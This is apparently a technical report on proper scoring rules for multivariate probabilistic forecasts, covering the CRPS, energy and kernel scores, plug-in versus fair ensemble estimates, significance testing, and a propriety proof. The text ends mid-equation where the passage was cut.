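# Kernel and energy scores for multivariate probabilistic forecasts, and their resistance to outliers

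## Probabilistic forecasts and proper scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over possible outcomes. For tomorrow's noon temperature, for example, it gives the likelihood of each value instead of a single prediction. Forecasters of weather, floods, epidemics, energy supply and financial risk now routinely issue such forecasts, and their users need a way to evaluate a distribution once the outcome is known. A scoring rule, or score, is a function that assigns a penalty to a distribution and an outcome. The energy score and the wider family of kernel scores, which includes it, can evaluate forecasts of several quantities at once and require only samples from the forecaster.

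### Predictive distributions and ensembles

A forecaster's predictive distribution is the probability distribution she states for a future outcome. The outcome may be a yes or no (whether it rains in London tomorrow), a number, or a list of numbers. *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) gives tomorrow's rainfall in Cambridge and in Oxford as an example of a list. For a list, the predictive distribution must be joint, because separate distributions for each number leave out how the numbers depend on each other.

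Two forecasters predict the wind speed at noon tomorrow at two sites. Forecaster A gives probability ½ to 4 metres per second at both sites and ½ to 12 at both. Forecaster B gives probability ½ to 4 at the first site and 12 at the second, and ½ to the reverse. Both forecasters therefore give each site an even chance of 4 or 12. But for a grid operator with a wind farm at each site, the forecasts are very different. A expects both farms to be nearly idle or both to be busy, while B is certain that one will be nearly idle and the other busy.

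Predictive distributions over many quantities rarely come as a formula. Forecasters usually represent them with an ensemble, which is a finite set of samples. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes how weather centres make one. The centres perturb their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, run a numerical weather model forward from each perturbed state, and treat the results as draws from the predictive distribution. Each member is a complete weather forecast, so the ensemble also represents the dependence between sites. Bayesian statisticians produce a similar set of samples when they simulate from a fitted model.

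An ensemble can be a poor predictive distribution. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure 48 hours ahead, from a five-member ensemble that the University of Washington ran over the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. The ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread among the members was only 2.13 millibars, so the ensemble was overconfident. Overconfidence is common in ensembles because perturbing the starting state captures only some of the sources of error.

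### Proper scores and their divergences

Write P for the predictive distribution, y for the outcome and S(P, y) for the penalty. A single penalty says little, since rain does not refute a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance. What counts is the average over many occasions, and its theoretical counterpart is the expected score when outcomes come from a distribution Q:

S(P, Q) = E S(P, Y), with Y drawn from Q.

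A score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q in the class of distributions under consideration, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. If Q is the true distribution of the outcomes, forecasting Q minimizes the long-run average penalty. Q can also represent the forecaster's own belief, in which case a strictly proper score gives her no reason to report anything else.

The gap between the two sides is the divergence,

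d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q).

The divergence is never negative for a proper score, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when P = Q. The term S(Q, Q), called the entropy, is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives because the outcome is random. No forecaster can reduce the entropy, so only the divergence separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but propriety constrains the ranking of the other forecasts much less. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. In practice every forecaster is imperfect, so the choice among proper scores still matters.

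### A binary event: Brier score and absolute error

The simplest case shows what can go wrong. An event happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the forecaster states a probability p, and the true probability is q. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the entropy. The first is the divergence, which is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

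Absolute error, |p − y|, looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p, a straight line in p. A straight line has its minimum at an end, so a forecaster who believes that q is above ½ does best to announce certainty. With q = 0.7 the expected penalties are:

| Stated probability p | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
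| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The same fault causes serious errors in forecasts of continuous quantities. The "linear score", for which higher is better, is the forecast's probability density at the outcome. For a binary event, it is equivalent to absolute error with the sign reversed. Gneiting and Raftery tried it on the overconfident pressure ensemble. They replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the members, and looked for the r with the best average score. Since the ensemble was too narrow, r should be above 1. Four proper scores gave values between 1.62 and 2.41, so they agreed on the direction of the correction but differed a good deal on its size. The linear score gave 0.05, and a related score, the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome,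 gave 0.02. Tuning the system by either of these two scores would have reduced an overconfident forecast to nearly a single number.

### The logarithmic score and its need for a density

The best-known strictly proper score for general outcomes is the logarithmic score, −log p(y), where p is the predictive density (or, for discrete outcomes, the probability). I. J. Good proposed it in 1952. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and choosing a model to minimise its total over a data set is maximum likelihood estimation. The score also applies to forecasts of several quantities, such as a joint density for the wind at two sites.

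The logarithmic score requires a density p(y), which an ensemble does not have. An ensemble of fifty members puts probability 1/50 on each of fifty points and none anywhere else. If we treat it as a discrete distribution, the penalty is infinite whenever the outcome does not coincide with a member. We can smooth the members into a density, or fit a normal distribution as in the pressure study, but the score then depends on the smoothing or the fit as well as on the ensemble.

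Simulators and many generative models raise the same problem. In *Generalized Engression Models*, Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) fit a neural network that turns known conditions and random noise into a possible outcome. Running it again with fresh noise gives another draw, but no formula gives the probability of an outcome. One of their applications predicts which of 242 plant species are present on a plot of arctic land. There are 2²⁴² possible patterns, and the 600 plots in the data are far too few to estimate a separate probability for each.

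Even where a density exists, some forecasters object to the logarithmic score because it depends only on the density at the outcome. A forecaster who put most of her probability very close to the observed value gets no credit for it. The statistician José Bernardo defended this property in 1979, arguing that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that are sensitive to distance, and Gneiting and Raftery agree, particularly for predictive distributions with several peaks. They also cite a 2005 forecasting challenge in which entrants used densities to predict discrete values, and the logarithmic score encouraged them to put artificial spikes of density on the possible targets.

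### The continuous ranked probability score

For a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids densities altogether. Pick a threshold t. Whether the outcome is at most t is a binary event, to which the forecast gives the probability F(t), where F is the cumulative distribution function (CDF). The Brier score can grade that probability, and the CRPS adds up the results over all thresholds:

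CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise. If the predictive distribution has a finite mean, the same number has a second form, in terms of expected distances:

CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from P.

The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them, so |x − y| = ∫ (1{x ≤ t} − 1{y ≤ t})² dt. Averaging over draws X from F, and writing I for 1{y ≤ t}, gives E|X − y| = ∫ (F − 2FI + I) dt. Averaging over pairs of independent draws gives ½E|X − X′| = ∫ F(1 − F) dt. Subtracting the second expression from the first and using I = I² gives ∫ (F − I)² dt.

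A two-member ensemble can be used to check that the two forms agree. Suppose the members are 4 and 8 metres per second and the outcome is 5. In the CDF form, F is ½ between 4 and 8, so the squared error is ¼ throughout that range and the total is 4 × ¼ = 1. In the distance form, the members lie 1 and 3 away from the outcome, an average of 2. Two independent draws from the ensemble differ by 4 half of the time and by 0 otherwise, so their expected distance is 2. Subtracting half of that distance gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1 metre per second.

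The subtracted term is what makes the score honest. With E|X − y| alone, a forecaster would do best to pile all her probability on the median. The binary event shows the repair exactly. If X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then E|X − y| is the absolute error |p − y| and ½E|X − X′| is p(1 − p), and

|p − y| − p(1 − p) = (p − y)²

for both values of y. Subtracting the spread turns the improper absolute error into the Brier score.

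The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Its divergence is ∫ (F_P(t) − F_Q(t))² dt, which is symmetric in P and Q, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value, so a meteorologist can compare an ensemble directly with a single-valued forecast. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

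### From one quantity to several

The distance form extends to lists of numbers with hardly any change: put the Euclidean distance in place of the absolute difference. The result is the energy score,

E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β,

with an exponent β strictly between 0 and 2, most often 1. Return to the two wind forecasters and suppose that both sites turn out to have 4 metres per second. The CRPS at each site is 2 for A and 2 for B, so no sum of site-by-site scores can separate them. The energy score with β = 1 is 2.83 for A and 5.17 for B.

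The same recipe works with functions other than Euclidean distance. A kernel score is E h(X, y) − ½E h(X, X′), where h is any conditionally negative definite kernel. Such a kernel is a symmetric function for which the double sum of aᵢaⱼh(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never positive when the weights aᵢ add to zero, and this condition makes the score proper. The Brier score, the CRPS and the energy score are all kernel scores, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains. The logarithmic score is not, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024).

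Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, seeking a rule that weather forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy stated this property in general form in 1956, and Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" for it in 1968. James Matheson and Winkler proposed the CRPS in 1976. The kernel score is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions used in machine learning, which Gretton and colleagues devised in 2006 to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Choosing a forecast to minimise the MMD is equivalent to minimising the expected kernel score, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025).

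The energy score takes its name from Gábor Székely's energy statistics, which compare distributions through expected distances between draws, by analogy with potential energy in physics. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) turned Székely's idea into a score for forecasts in the first version of *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Their 2005 revision added the general construction from negative definite kernels, and the journal article followed in 2007. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) appeared online in December 2006 and in print in 2007. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) credits Dawid with the name "kernel scores".

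### Sign and factor conventions

In this report, scores are penalties, so lower is better. Most recent papers use this convention, but Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign. The energy score here has the form above, with a factor of 1 on the first term and ½ on the second. Much of the literature on statistical inference uses twice that quantity.

The Brier score also has two versions, which differ by a factor of 2. Brier's original sums the squared errors over all categories, which gives 2(p − y)² for a binary event. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) uses the kernel that is 0 for identical outcomes and 1 for different ones, which gives (p − y)² under the convention here. Some definitions of the kernel score also subtract ½h(y, y), which does not depend on the forecast and is zero when h is a distance.

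None of these choices changes how forecasts rank, as long as one knows whether higher or lower scores are better. The factor of two does matter when a score replaces the log-likelihood in a Bayesian posterior, because doubling the score doubles the weight of the data relative to the prior.

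## Computing the scores from samples and comparing forecasters

A kernel score can be computed directly from an ensemble forecast. The score is the average distance between the forecast and the observation, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Sums over the ensemble members estimate both averages, and there are two common ways to form the second sum. With fifty members they give nearly the same score, but with five or ten the choice can change which forecaster scores best.

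### What the two terms measure

In the energy score, E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β, the first term is the average distance, raised to the power β, between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the same average for two independent draws from the forecast, which measures the forecast's spread. Other kernel scores replace the distance with h. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) notes that with β = 1 the energy score, like the CRPS, puts single-valued forecasts and ensembles on the same scale, in the unit of the observed variable.

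As in the CRPS, the second term prevents a forecaster from improving her expected score by claiming false certainty. Suppose that the outcome is equally likely to be (0,0), (2,0) or (0,2), and take β = 1. A forecaster who states exactly this has an average distance of 1.517 from the outcome. A rival who puts all her probability on (0.42, 0.42), the point with the smallest average distance to the three possible outcomes, gets 1.288, so she would have the better score on the first term alone. But the full score subtracts half the forecast's spread. This gives the true forecast 1.517 − 0.759 = 0.759 after rounding, while the rival's forecast has no spread and still scores 1.288.

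Spreading a forecast out raises the first term as well as the amount subtracted, so a forecaster does not gain simply by being vague. A forecaster who gives equal probability to (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4) doubles the amount subtracted, to 1.517, but her average distance from the outcome rises to 2.772, and her score is 1.254.

### The plug-in and fair estimates

Let the ensemble have members x₁, …, x_m. The plug-in estimate replaces both expectations with averages over the members:

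(1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, y) − (1/(2m²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The unbiased estimate, usually called the fair score, changes only the second divisor:

(1/m) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, y) − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The double sum has m² terms, but m of them compare a member with itself and are zero. If the members are independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, the other m(m − 1) terms each have expectation E h(X, X′). Dividing by m(m − 1) therefore recovers the spread on average, while dividing by m² gives only (1 − 1/m) of it. The plug-in estimate subtracts too little, and on average it exceeds the fair one by

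E h(X, X′)/(2m), which for the energy score is E‖X − X′‖^β/(2m).

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived this excess for the CRPS in *On the effect of ensemble size*. The same argument works for any kernel score with h(x, x) = 0, as noted in *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package.

The excess depends on the ensemble's size and spread, not on the outcome. When the members come from the true distribution, the expected plug-in score is (1 + 1/m) times the expected fair score. That is 50% more for two members, 10% more for ten and 2% more for fifty. For the CRPS, Ferro and his co-authors also adjust for differences in ensemble size. They estimate the plug-in score that a system with m members would have had with M by subtracting (M − m)/(2Mm) times the average distance between distinct members. This adjustment can show that a system scored better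 only because its ensemble was larger.

### A three-member example

In this example, the members are (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), the outcome is (1,1) and β = 1. Each member lies √2 ≈ 1.414 from the outcome, so the first term is 1.414. The three distances between members are 2, 2 and 2.828, and their sum is 6.828. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 13.657.

- Plug-in score: 1.414 − 13.657/18 = 0.655.
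- Fair score: 1.414 − 13.657/12 = 0.276.

The average distance between distinct members is 2.276, and dividing it by 2m = 6 gives 0.379, which equals the gap between the two scores. With only three members, this excess makes up more than half of the plug-in score.

The Gaussian kernel score with bandwidth γ = 1 replaces each distance r with 1 − exp(−r²/2). The members' distance to the outcome becomes 0.632, and the three distances between members become 0.865, 0.865 and 0.982. The double sum is 5.422.

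| Score | Distance to outcome | Plug-in | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, β = 1 | 1.414 | 0.655 | 0.276 |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 | 0.632 | 0.331 | 0.180 |

The two rows are on different scales, so comparing 0.655 with 0.331 is meaningless. The fair Gaussian kernel score is occasionally negative. For example, it is −0.04 when the ensemble has two members at −1 and 1 and the outcome is 0. The plug-in score is never negative, because it is half the squared MMD between the ensemble and the outcome.

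### Scoring the ensemble or the distribution behind it

The plug-in score is appropriate when the m points are themselves the forecast, each with probability 1/m. If they are instead a random sample from the forecast distribution, the fair score is appropriate because it estimates the score of that distribution.

When computed from random samples, the plug-in score can favour samples from the wrong distribution, as Ferro showed in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014). He calls a score fair if its expected value, over both the members and the outcome, is lowest when the members come from the outcome's own distribution. The plug-in CRPS is not fair. Ferro considered outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and members from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation chosen by the forecaster. The standard deviation with the best expected plug-in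 CRPS was 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. Under the fair CRPS it was 1 at every ensemble size. Tuning a small ensemble by its plug-in score therefore makes it overconfident.

This does not contradict the propriety of the CRPS, because the plug-in score ranks sets of m points, and the best set is not a typical random sample. According to a 2012 result by Jochen Bröcker, which Ferro cites, the best positions are the quantiles at levels (i − ½)/m. For two members and a standard normal outcome, these are −0.67 and 0.67. A forecaster who can only draw at random cannot place her members there, but she can limit how much an unlucky draw worsens her score by drawing from a narrower distribution.

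There is still a good case for the plug-in score. People who make decisions from an ensemble usually have only its members, so scoringrules uses the plug-in version by default. Its documentation also gives the main objection, which is that an ensemble treated as the complete forecast distribution assigns zero probability to any outcome above its highest member. Few forecasters would endorse that. Ferro recommends choosing the score according to how people will use the ensemble. If they will treat it as a random sample, he advises scoring it as one. He reserves the plug-in score for cases where they will treat the members as the full list of possibilities, which he considers usually inappropriate.

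Recent papers differ on whether to use plug-in or fair scores. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a global weather model, uses the plug-in CRPS because it reflects the forecasts users would actually receive and the model's members are not independent and identically distributed. It reports that the difference is small at around fifty members, and makes an exception for a baseline whose full 51-member ensemble was not available. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair scores so that ensembles of different sizes are comparable, and *STIPP* (2026), on forecasts for the French Alps, uses the fair energy score with β = 1. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses the plug-in version to evaluate finished forecasts and the fair version for fine-tuning, where larger data sets limit the number of samples.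 The same considerations apply beyond kernel scores. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a finite-ensemble correction for the logarithmic score of a fitted normal distribution, and recommends using it when ensemble sizes differ or when the underlying distribution is of interest.

### When fair scores go wrong

The fair score is fair only if the members are independent draws. With two members and a single quantity, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart the members are. A forecaster who chose her own members could therefore issue −1,000 and 1,000 degrees every day and never receive a penalty.

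Milder forms of dependence arise by accident. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied corrections that adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the corrected members depend on one another. In the simplest case, the outcome is a predictable signal plus noise, and each member is the same signal plus its own noise. The correction can stretch or shrink the members' deviations from their mean. If signal and noise have equal variance and a ten-member ensemble is already perfectly reliable, the expected fair CRPS is lowest, by Roberts's formula, when the deviations are multiplied by 1.23. The apparent improvement therefore comes from making a good ensemble too wide. With fewer than three members, there is no optimum. Such dependence can also distort the plug-in score, though in this example its effect on the spread is much smaller.

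The fair scores have a different weakness, which matters when a computer searches for the lowest score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, point out that if all members but one equal the outcome, the fair CRPS is the same wherever the last member lies. The same is true of the fair energy score, because moving the last member a distance r from the outcome adds r/m to both the first term and the second, which is subtracted. The "almost fair" CRPS avoids this by taking a weighted average of the fair and plug-in scores, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in the paper's main experiment.

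### Computing cost and closed forms

Scoring an ensemble of m members requires m distances to the outcome and m(m − 1)/2 distances between members. That is 1,225 pairs for fifty members but almost 50 million for ten thousand, and each distance takes longer to compute as the number of forecast quantities grows. For a single quantity, sorting the members so that x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍m₎ makes the calculation faster, because the double sum of absolute differences then equals 2 Σᵢ (2i − m − 1)x₍ᵢ₎. Most of the computing time goes to sorting, which grows like m log m instead of m². Points in several dimensions have no such order, so the time needed to compute the energy score still grows like m². Averaging over a random selection of pairs is faster and still unbiased, but it adds noise.

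Some forecasts come as a formula, and then sampling may be unnecessary. If the forecast for one quantity is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write z = (y − μ)/σ. The CRPS is

σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the standard normal CDF and density. The formula follows from the two terms of the score, because X − y and X − X′ are both normal and the mean absolute value of a normal variable has a closed form. The CRPS of a mixture of normal distributions has a closed form for the same reason.

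For several quantities the choice of kernel makes a difference. Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, note that the energy score has no analytical expression for a general multivariate normal forecast, whereas the Gaussian kernel score does. With mean vector μ, covariance matrix Σ and the bandwidth convention used here, their result becomes

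½ + ½ det(I + 2Σ/γ²)^(−1/2) − det(I + Σ/γ²)^(−1/2) exp(−½(y − μ)ᵀ(Σ + γ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)).

Only the last term involves the outcome. Computing the energy score of such a forecast requires drawing samples or integrating numerically. Convenience is a poor reason to prefer the Gaussian kernel, though, because its bandwidth affects which errors the score can detect.

### Sampling noise

An unbiased estimate computed from a single sample can still be far from the exact score. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 0, the exact CRPS is 0.234. Fair scores from different ten-member samples of this forecast have a standard deviation of about 0.09, which falls to about 0.03 with fifty members. The plug-in score exceeds the exact score by an average of 0.056 with ten members and 0.011 with fifty.

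For large ensembles the noise shrinks like 1/√m and the excess like 1/m, so the noise matters more in a single score. Averaging over many occasions reduces the noise but not the excess, so the excess eventually matters more. If the draws are independent, a hundred such occasions reduce the noise of the ten-member average to about 0.009, but the excess is still 0.056. When two forecasters have ensembles of the same size, part of the excess cancels. The remainder is proportional to the difference in their spreads and favours the narrower forecast.

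*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) notes that small ensembles can be enough to estimate how two forecasting systems would compare if both had very large ensembles. This requires the members of each ensemble to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Developers can therefore test a change with a small ensemble before running a full-sized one.

### From average scores to a ranking

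To compare two forecasters, score both on the same n occasions and average. The lower average wins, but the gap may be due to chance. Ferro's paper includes a typical case, two seasonal forecasting systems for rainfall:

| System | Plug-in CRPS, mm per month | Fair CRPS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | 51 | 49 | 8.8 |
| Météo-France | 42 | 39 | 6.5 |

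Both versions of the score favour Météo-France. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(8.8² + 6.5²) = 10.9, larger than the difference itself. But both systems faced the same seasons, and a season that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The right quantity to study is the paired difference on each occasion,

dᵢ = S(Aᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Bᵢ, yᵢ),

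which removes the difficulty that the two have in common. If the two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the standard error of the difference would fall from 10.9 to 4.1, and a gap of 9 or 10 would look much more convincing.

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano turned this idea into a test in 1995. Waghmare and Ziegel list it first among the methods for comparing two forecasters, alongside several later ones. Its statistic is

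t = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = c₀ + 2(c₁ + … + c_K),

where d̄ is the average difference and c_k is the covariance between differences that are k occasions apart. If the forecasters are equally good and n is large, t is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The covariances are there because forecast errors persist. A ten-day forecast issued today and another issued tomorrow cover almost the same weather, and treating them as independent evidence would make the standard error too small. The test also assumes that the differences behave similarly throughout the period, which a change in either system can upset.

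Many studies report a skill score, 1 − S̄/S̄_ref, where S̄ is the forecaster's average score and S̄_ref is that of a reference forecast. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, if the reference gives a 20% chance of rain and the Brier skill is computed separately for each day, the forecaster's penalty is divided by 0.64 on wet days and 0.04 on dry ones, so errors on dry days count sixteen times as much. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 50% chance then maximizes expected skill by stating 6%. Dividing the forecaster's long-run average score by the reference's largely removes this incentive, and it doesn't change how forecasters rank over a fixed set of occasions. The reference also needs a suitable ensemble size. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel describe how a small ensemble that is better than random can still show negative skill under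 the plug-in score if the reference is in effect an infinitely large ensemble.

### The Variant Nowcast Hub comparison

The United States SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, a collaborative project launched in 2024, collects weekly estimates of each coronavirus variant's share in every state. Laboratories often take two weeks or more to report a sequenced sample, so even the current shares are uncertain. An estimate of them is called a nowcast. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, used the Hub's rules to test 13 models on past data. The test covered the fifty states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., on 106 weekly dates from August 2022 to August 2024. For each date, the models predicted the variant shares for 42 days, from 31 days before it to 10 days after.

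Twelve of the models were hierarchical regressions, which estimate a separate trend for each state but pull the trends towards a common average. The thirteenth, the baseline, used a single trend for the whole country. To form a predictive distribution, the researchers took 100 draws of the variant shares from each fitted model and simulated 100 sets of counts from each draw. They scored the resulting 10,000 samples against the counts reported 91 days later, using the plug-in energy score. They also computed a Brier score for the average predicted shares, which ignores the spread of the forecast. The table gives some of the results.

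| Model | Mean energy score | Median energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic trend, correlated variants, extra count variation | 1.998 | 1.205 | 0.264 |
| Linear trend, shared variance, extra count variation | 2.194 | 1.210 | 0.261 |
| Linear trend, correlated variants | 2.277 | 1.199 | 0.262 |
| Cubic trend, shared variance | 3.046 | 1.314 | 0.275 |
| Baseline | 2.739 | 1.257 | 0.268 |

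Eleven of the twelve hierarchical models beat the baseline on every measure. The most complex model had the best mean energy score, 27% below the baseline's. Its median energy score was only 4% below the baseline's, and a simpler model with a linear trend had the best median. The mean is higher than the median because all the models did extremely badly in some places and weeks, and a few very large scores can dominate an average. MacArthur and colleagues preferred the mean because they wanted to improve forecasts in the hardest cases. Propriety also concerns the mean score, so a forecaster who aims for the lowest median score may have reason to misstate her distribution.

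The result also depends on the unit being scored. The researchers scored counts rather than shares, so the same error in a share produces a larger distance where laboratories sequenced more samples. The national total fell from about 2,900 sequences a day in 2022 to about 265 in 2024. An overall average therefore gives more weight to the early period and the states with the most data, where the hierarchical models also had their clearest advantage. Even so, the baseline was the best model in only 3 of the 52 locations and on at most 4 of the 106 dates.

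The 10,000 samples come in 100 groups that each share one draw of the variant shares, so the plug-in excess could be as large as 1/200 of the average distance between samples, compared with 1/20,000 for independent samples. That is roughly 1% of the score for a well-calibrated forecast, which is too little to matter in comparisons with the baseline but more than the gap between some of the closest models. The paper's formula omits the square root when defining the length of a vector, leaving the sum of squares. Taken literally, this would make the score depend only on the forecast's mean. It is probably a slip, because in an example from Georgia, two models had nearly the same mean forecast, but the one with wider, more realistic intervals scored better.

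MacArthur and colleagues report no standard errors or significance tests for these differences. A suitable test would start from the 106 weekly averages for each pair of models. Each prediction window lasts 42 days and a new one starts every week, so each window overlaps the next five. The variance in the Diebold–Mariano statistic should therefore include at least five lags. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a few differences would look significant by chance. The 27% advantage over the baseline is large, and most of the other hierarchical models also beat it. The order of the best two models, with mean scores of 1.998 and 2.050, is much less certain.

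## Why the true distribution alone minimises the expected score

Ranking forecasters by their average kernel score is justified only if nobody can expect to do better than a forecaster who states the true distribution. A few lines of algebra prove that this condition holds, and show that a wrong forecast raises the expected score by a squared distance between the forecast and the truth. For the energy score, this distance is zero only when the forecast is the true distribution, but for some other commonly used scores it is also zero for many wrong forecasts.

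### The excess score of a wrong forecast

Let the outcome Y come from the true distribution Q, and let a forecaster state P. Write X and X′ for independent draws from P, and Y′ for a second independent draw from Q. Averaging the kernel score over the outcome gives

S(P, Q) = E h(X, Y) − ½E h(X, X′).

If the forecaster states Q itself, her draws have the same distribution as the outcome, so her expected score is

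S(Q, Q) = E h(Y, Y′) − ½E h(Y, Y′) = ½E h(Y, Y′).

The difference between the two is the divergence, or excess expected score:

d(P, Q) = E h(X, Y) − ½E h(X, X′) − ½E h(Y, Y′).

The three terms fit into one expression. Let P − Q stand for the probabilities of P minus those of Q. Multiplying out the product of P − Q with itself gives one term for two draws from P, one for two draws from Q, and minus twice the mixed term, so

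d(P, Q) = −½ ∬ h(x, y) d(P − Q)(x) d(P − Q)(y).

P and Q each have total probability 1, so the weights in P − Q sum to zero. Conditionally negative definite kernels are defined by a condition on weights that sum to zero.

### Why the excess is never negative

Suppose first that P and Q are each supported on finitely many points, as ensembles are. Let z₁, …, z_n be the points with positive probability under P or Q, and let aᵢ be the probability of zᵢ under P minus its probability under Q. The aᵢ add to zero, so the double sum of aᵢaⱼh(zᵢ, zⱼ) is not positive. The excess is −½ times that sum, so it is not negative.

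For general distributions, draw n points from P with weight 1/n each and n points from Q with weight −1/n each. The double sum is again never positive, so neither is its average over all possible draws. If h is zero for identical points, that average is

(1 − 1/n)[E h(X, X′) + E h(Y, Y′)] − 2E h(X, Y).

As n grows, this approaches −2d(P, Q), so d(P, Q) cannot be negative. The argument requires E h(X, X′) and E h(Y, Y′) to be finite. If only E h(X, Y) is infinite, the forecaster's expected score is infinite and therefore higher than that of the true distribution.

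The condition on h is essential, and not every distance satisfies it. For example, two hubs and three towns might be connected only by 1 km roads from each hub to each town. By road, the two hubs are 2 km apart, and so are any two towns. The next breakdown is equally likely to happen in any of the three towns. A forecaster who states this has an expected score of ½ × 4/3 = 0.67 km. A rival who gives probability ½ to each hub has an expected score of 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 km, although the breakdown certainly won't be at a hub. With road distance as h, a forecast that is certain to be wrong therefore has a lower expected score than the true distribution.

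### Distances between embedded distributions

One way to guarantee the condition is to represent every outcome x by a vector ψ(x) and let h be the squared distance between vectors, h(x, y) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(y)‖². The vectors may have infinitely many coordinates, as long as they belong to a Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles work as they do in ordinary geometry. When the weights add to zero, expanding the square gives

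Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ‖ψ(xᵢ) − ψ(xⱼ)‖² = −2‖Σᵢ aᵢψ(xᵢ)‖²,

which is never positive. The same expansion applied to P − Q gives

d(P, Q) = ‖E ψ(X) − E ψ(Y)‖².

The kernel represents each distribution by its average vector, and the excess expected score is the squared distance between the two averages. Waghmare and Ziegel show that every kernel score can be represented this way. For the CRPS, ψ(x) is the step function that equals 1 at thresholds t ≥ x and 0 below. The average step function is the CDF, so the squared distance is the CRPS divergence ∫ (F_P(t) − F_Q(t))² dt.

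Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had studied this quantity under two other names. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, define the energy distance between two distributions as

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is twice the excess of the energy score with β = 1. Other authors use the name for the square root of this quantity, and in their terms the excess is half the squared energy distance. That it is never negative has a simple reading: a draw from P and a draw from Q are on average at least as far apart as two draws from the same distribution, if one averages the latter distance over P and Q.

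In machine learning, the starting point is usually a positive definite kernel k, which measures similarity instead of distance. Its double sums are never negative, whatever the weights add up to. The kernel represents a distribution P by the function Φ(P) = E k(·, X). For the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2γ²), one obtains Φ(P) by centring a bell curve of width γ on every draw and averaging the curves. The MMD is the distance between Φ(P) and Φ(Q) in the Hilbert space that belongs to k. It is also the largest difference between E f(X) and E f(Y) over all functions f in that space with length at most 1, hence the name maximum mean discrepancy. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, prove that

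MMD²(P, Q) = 2d(P, Q),

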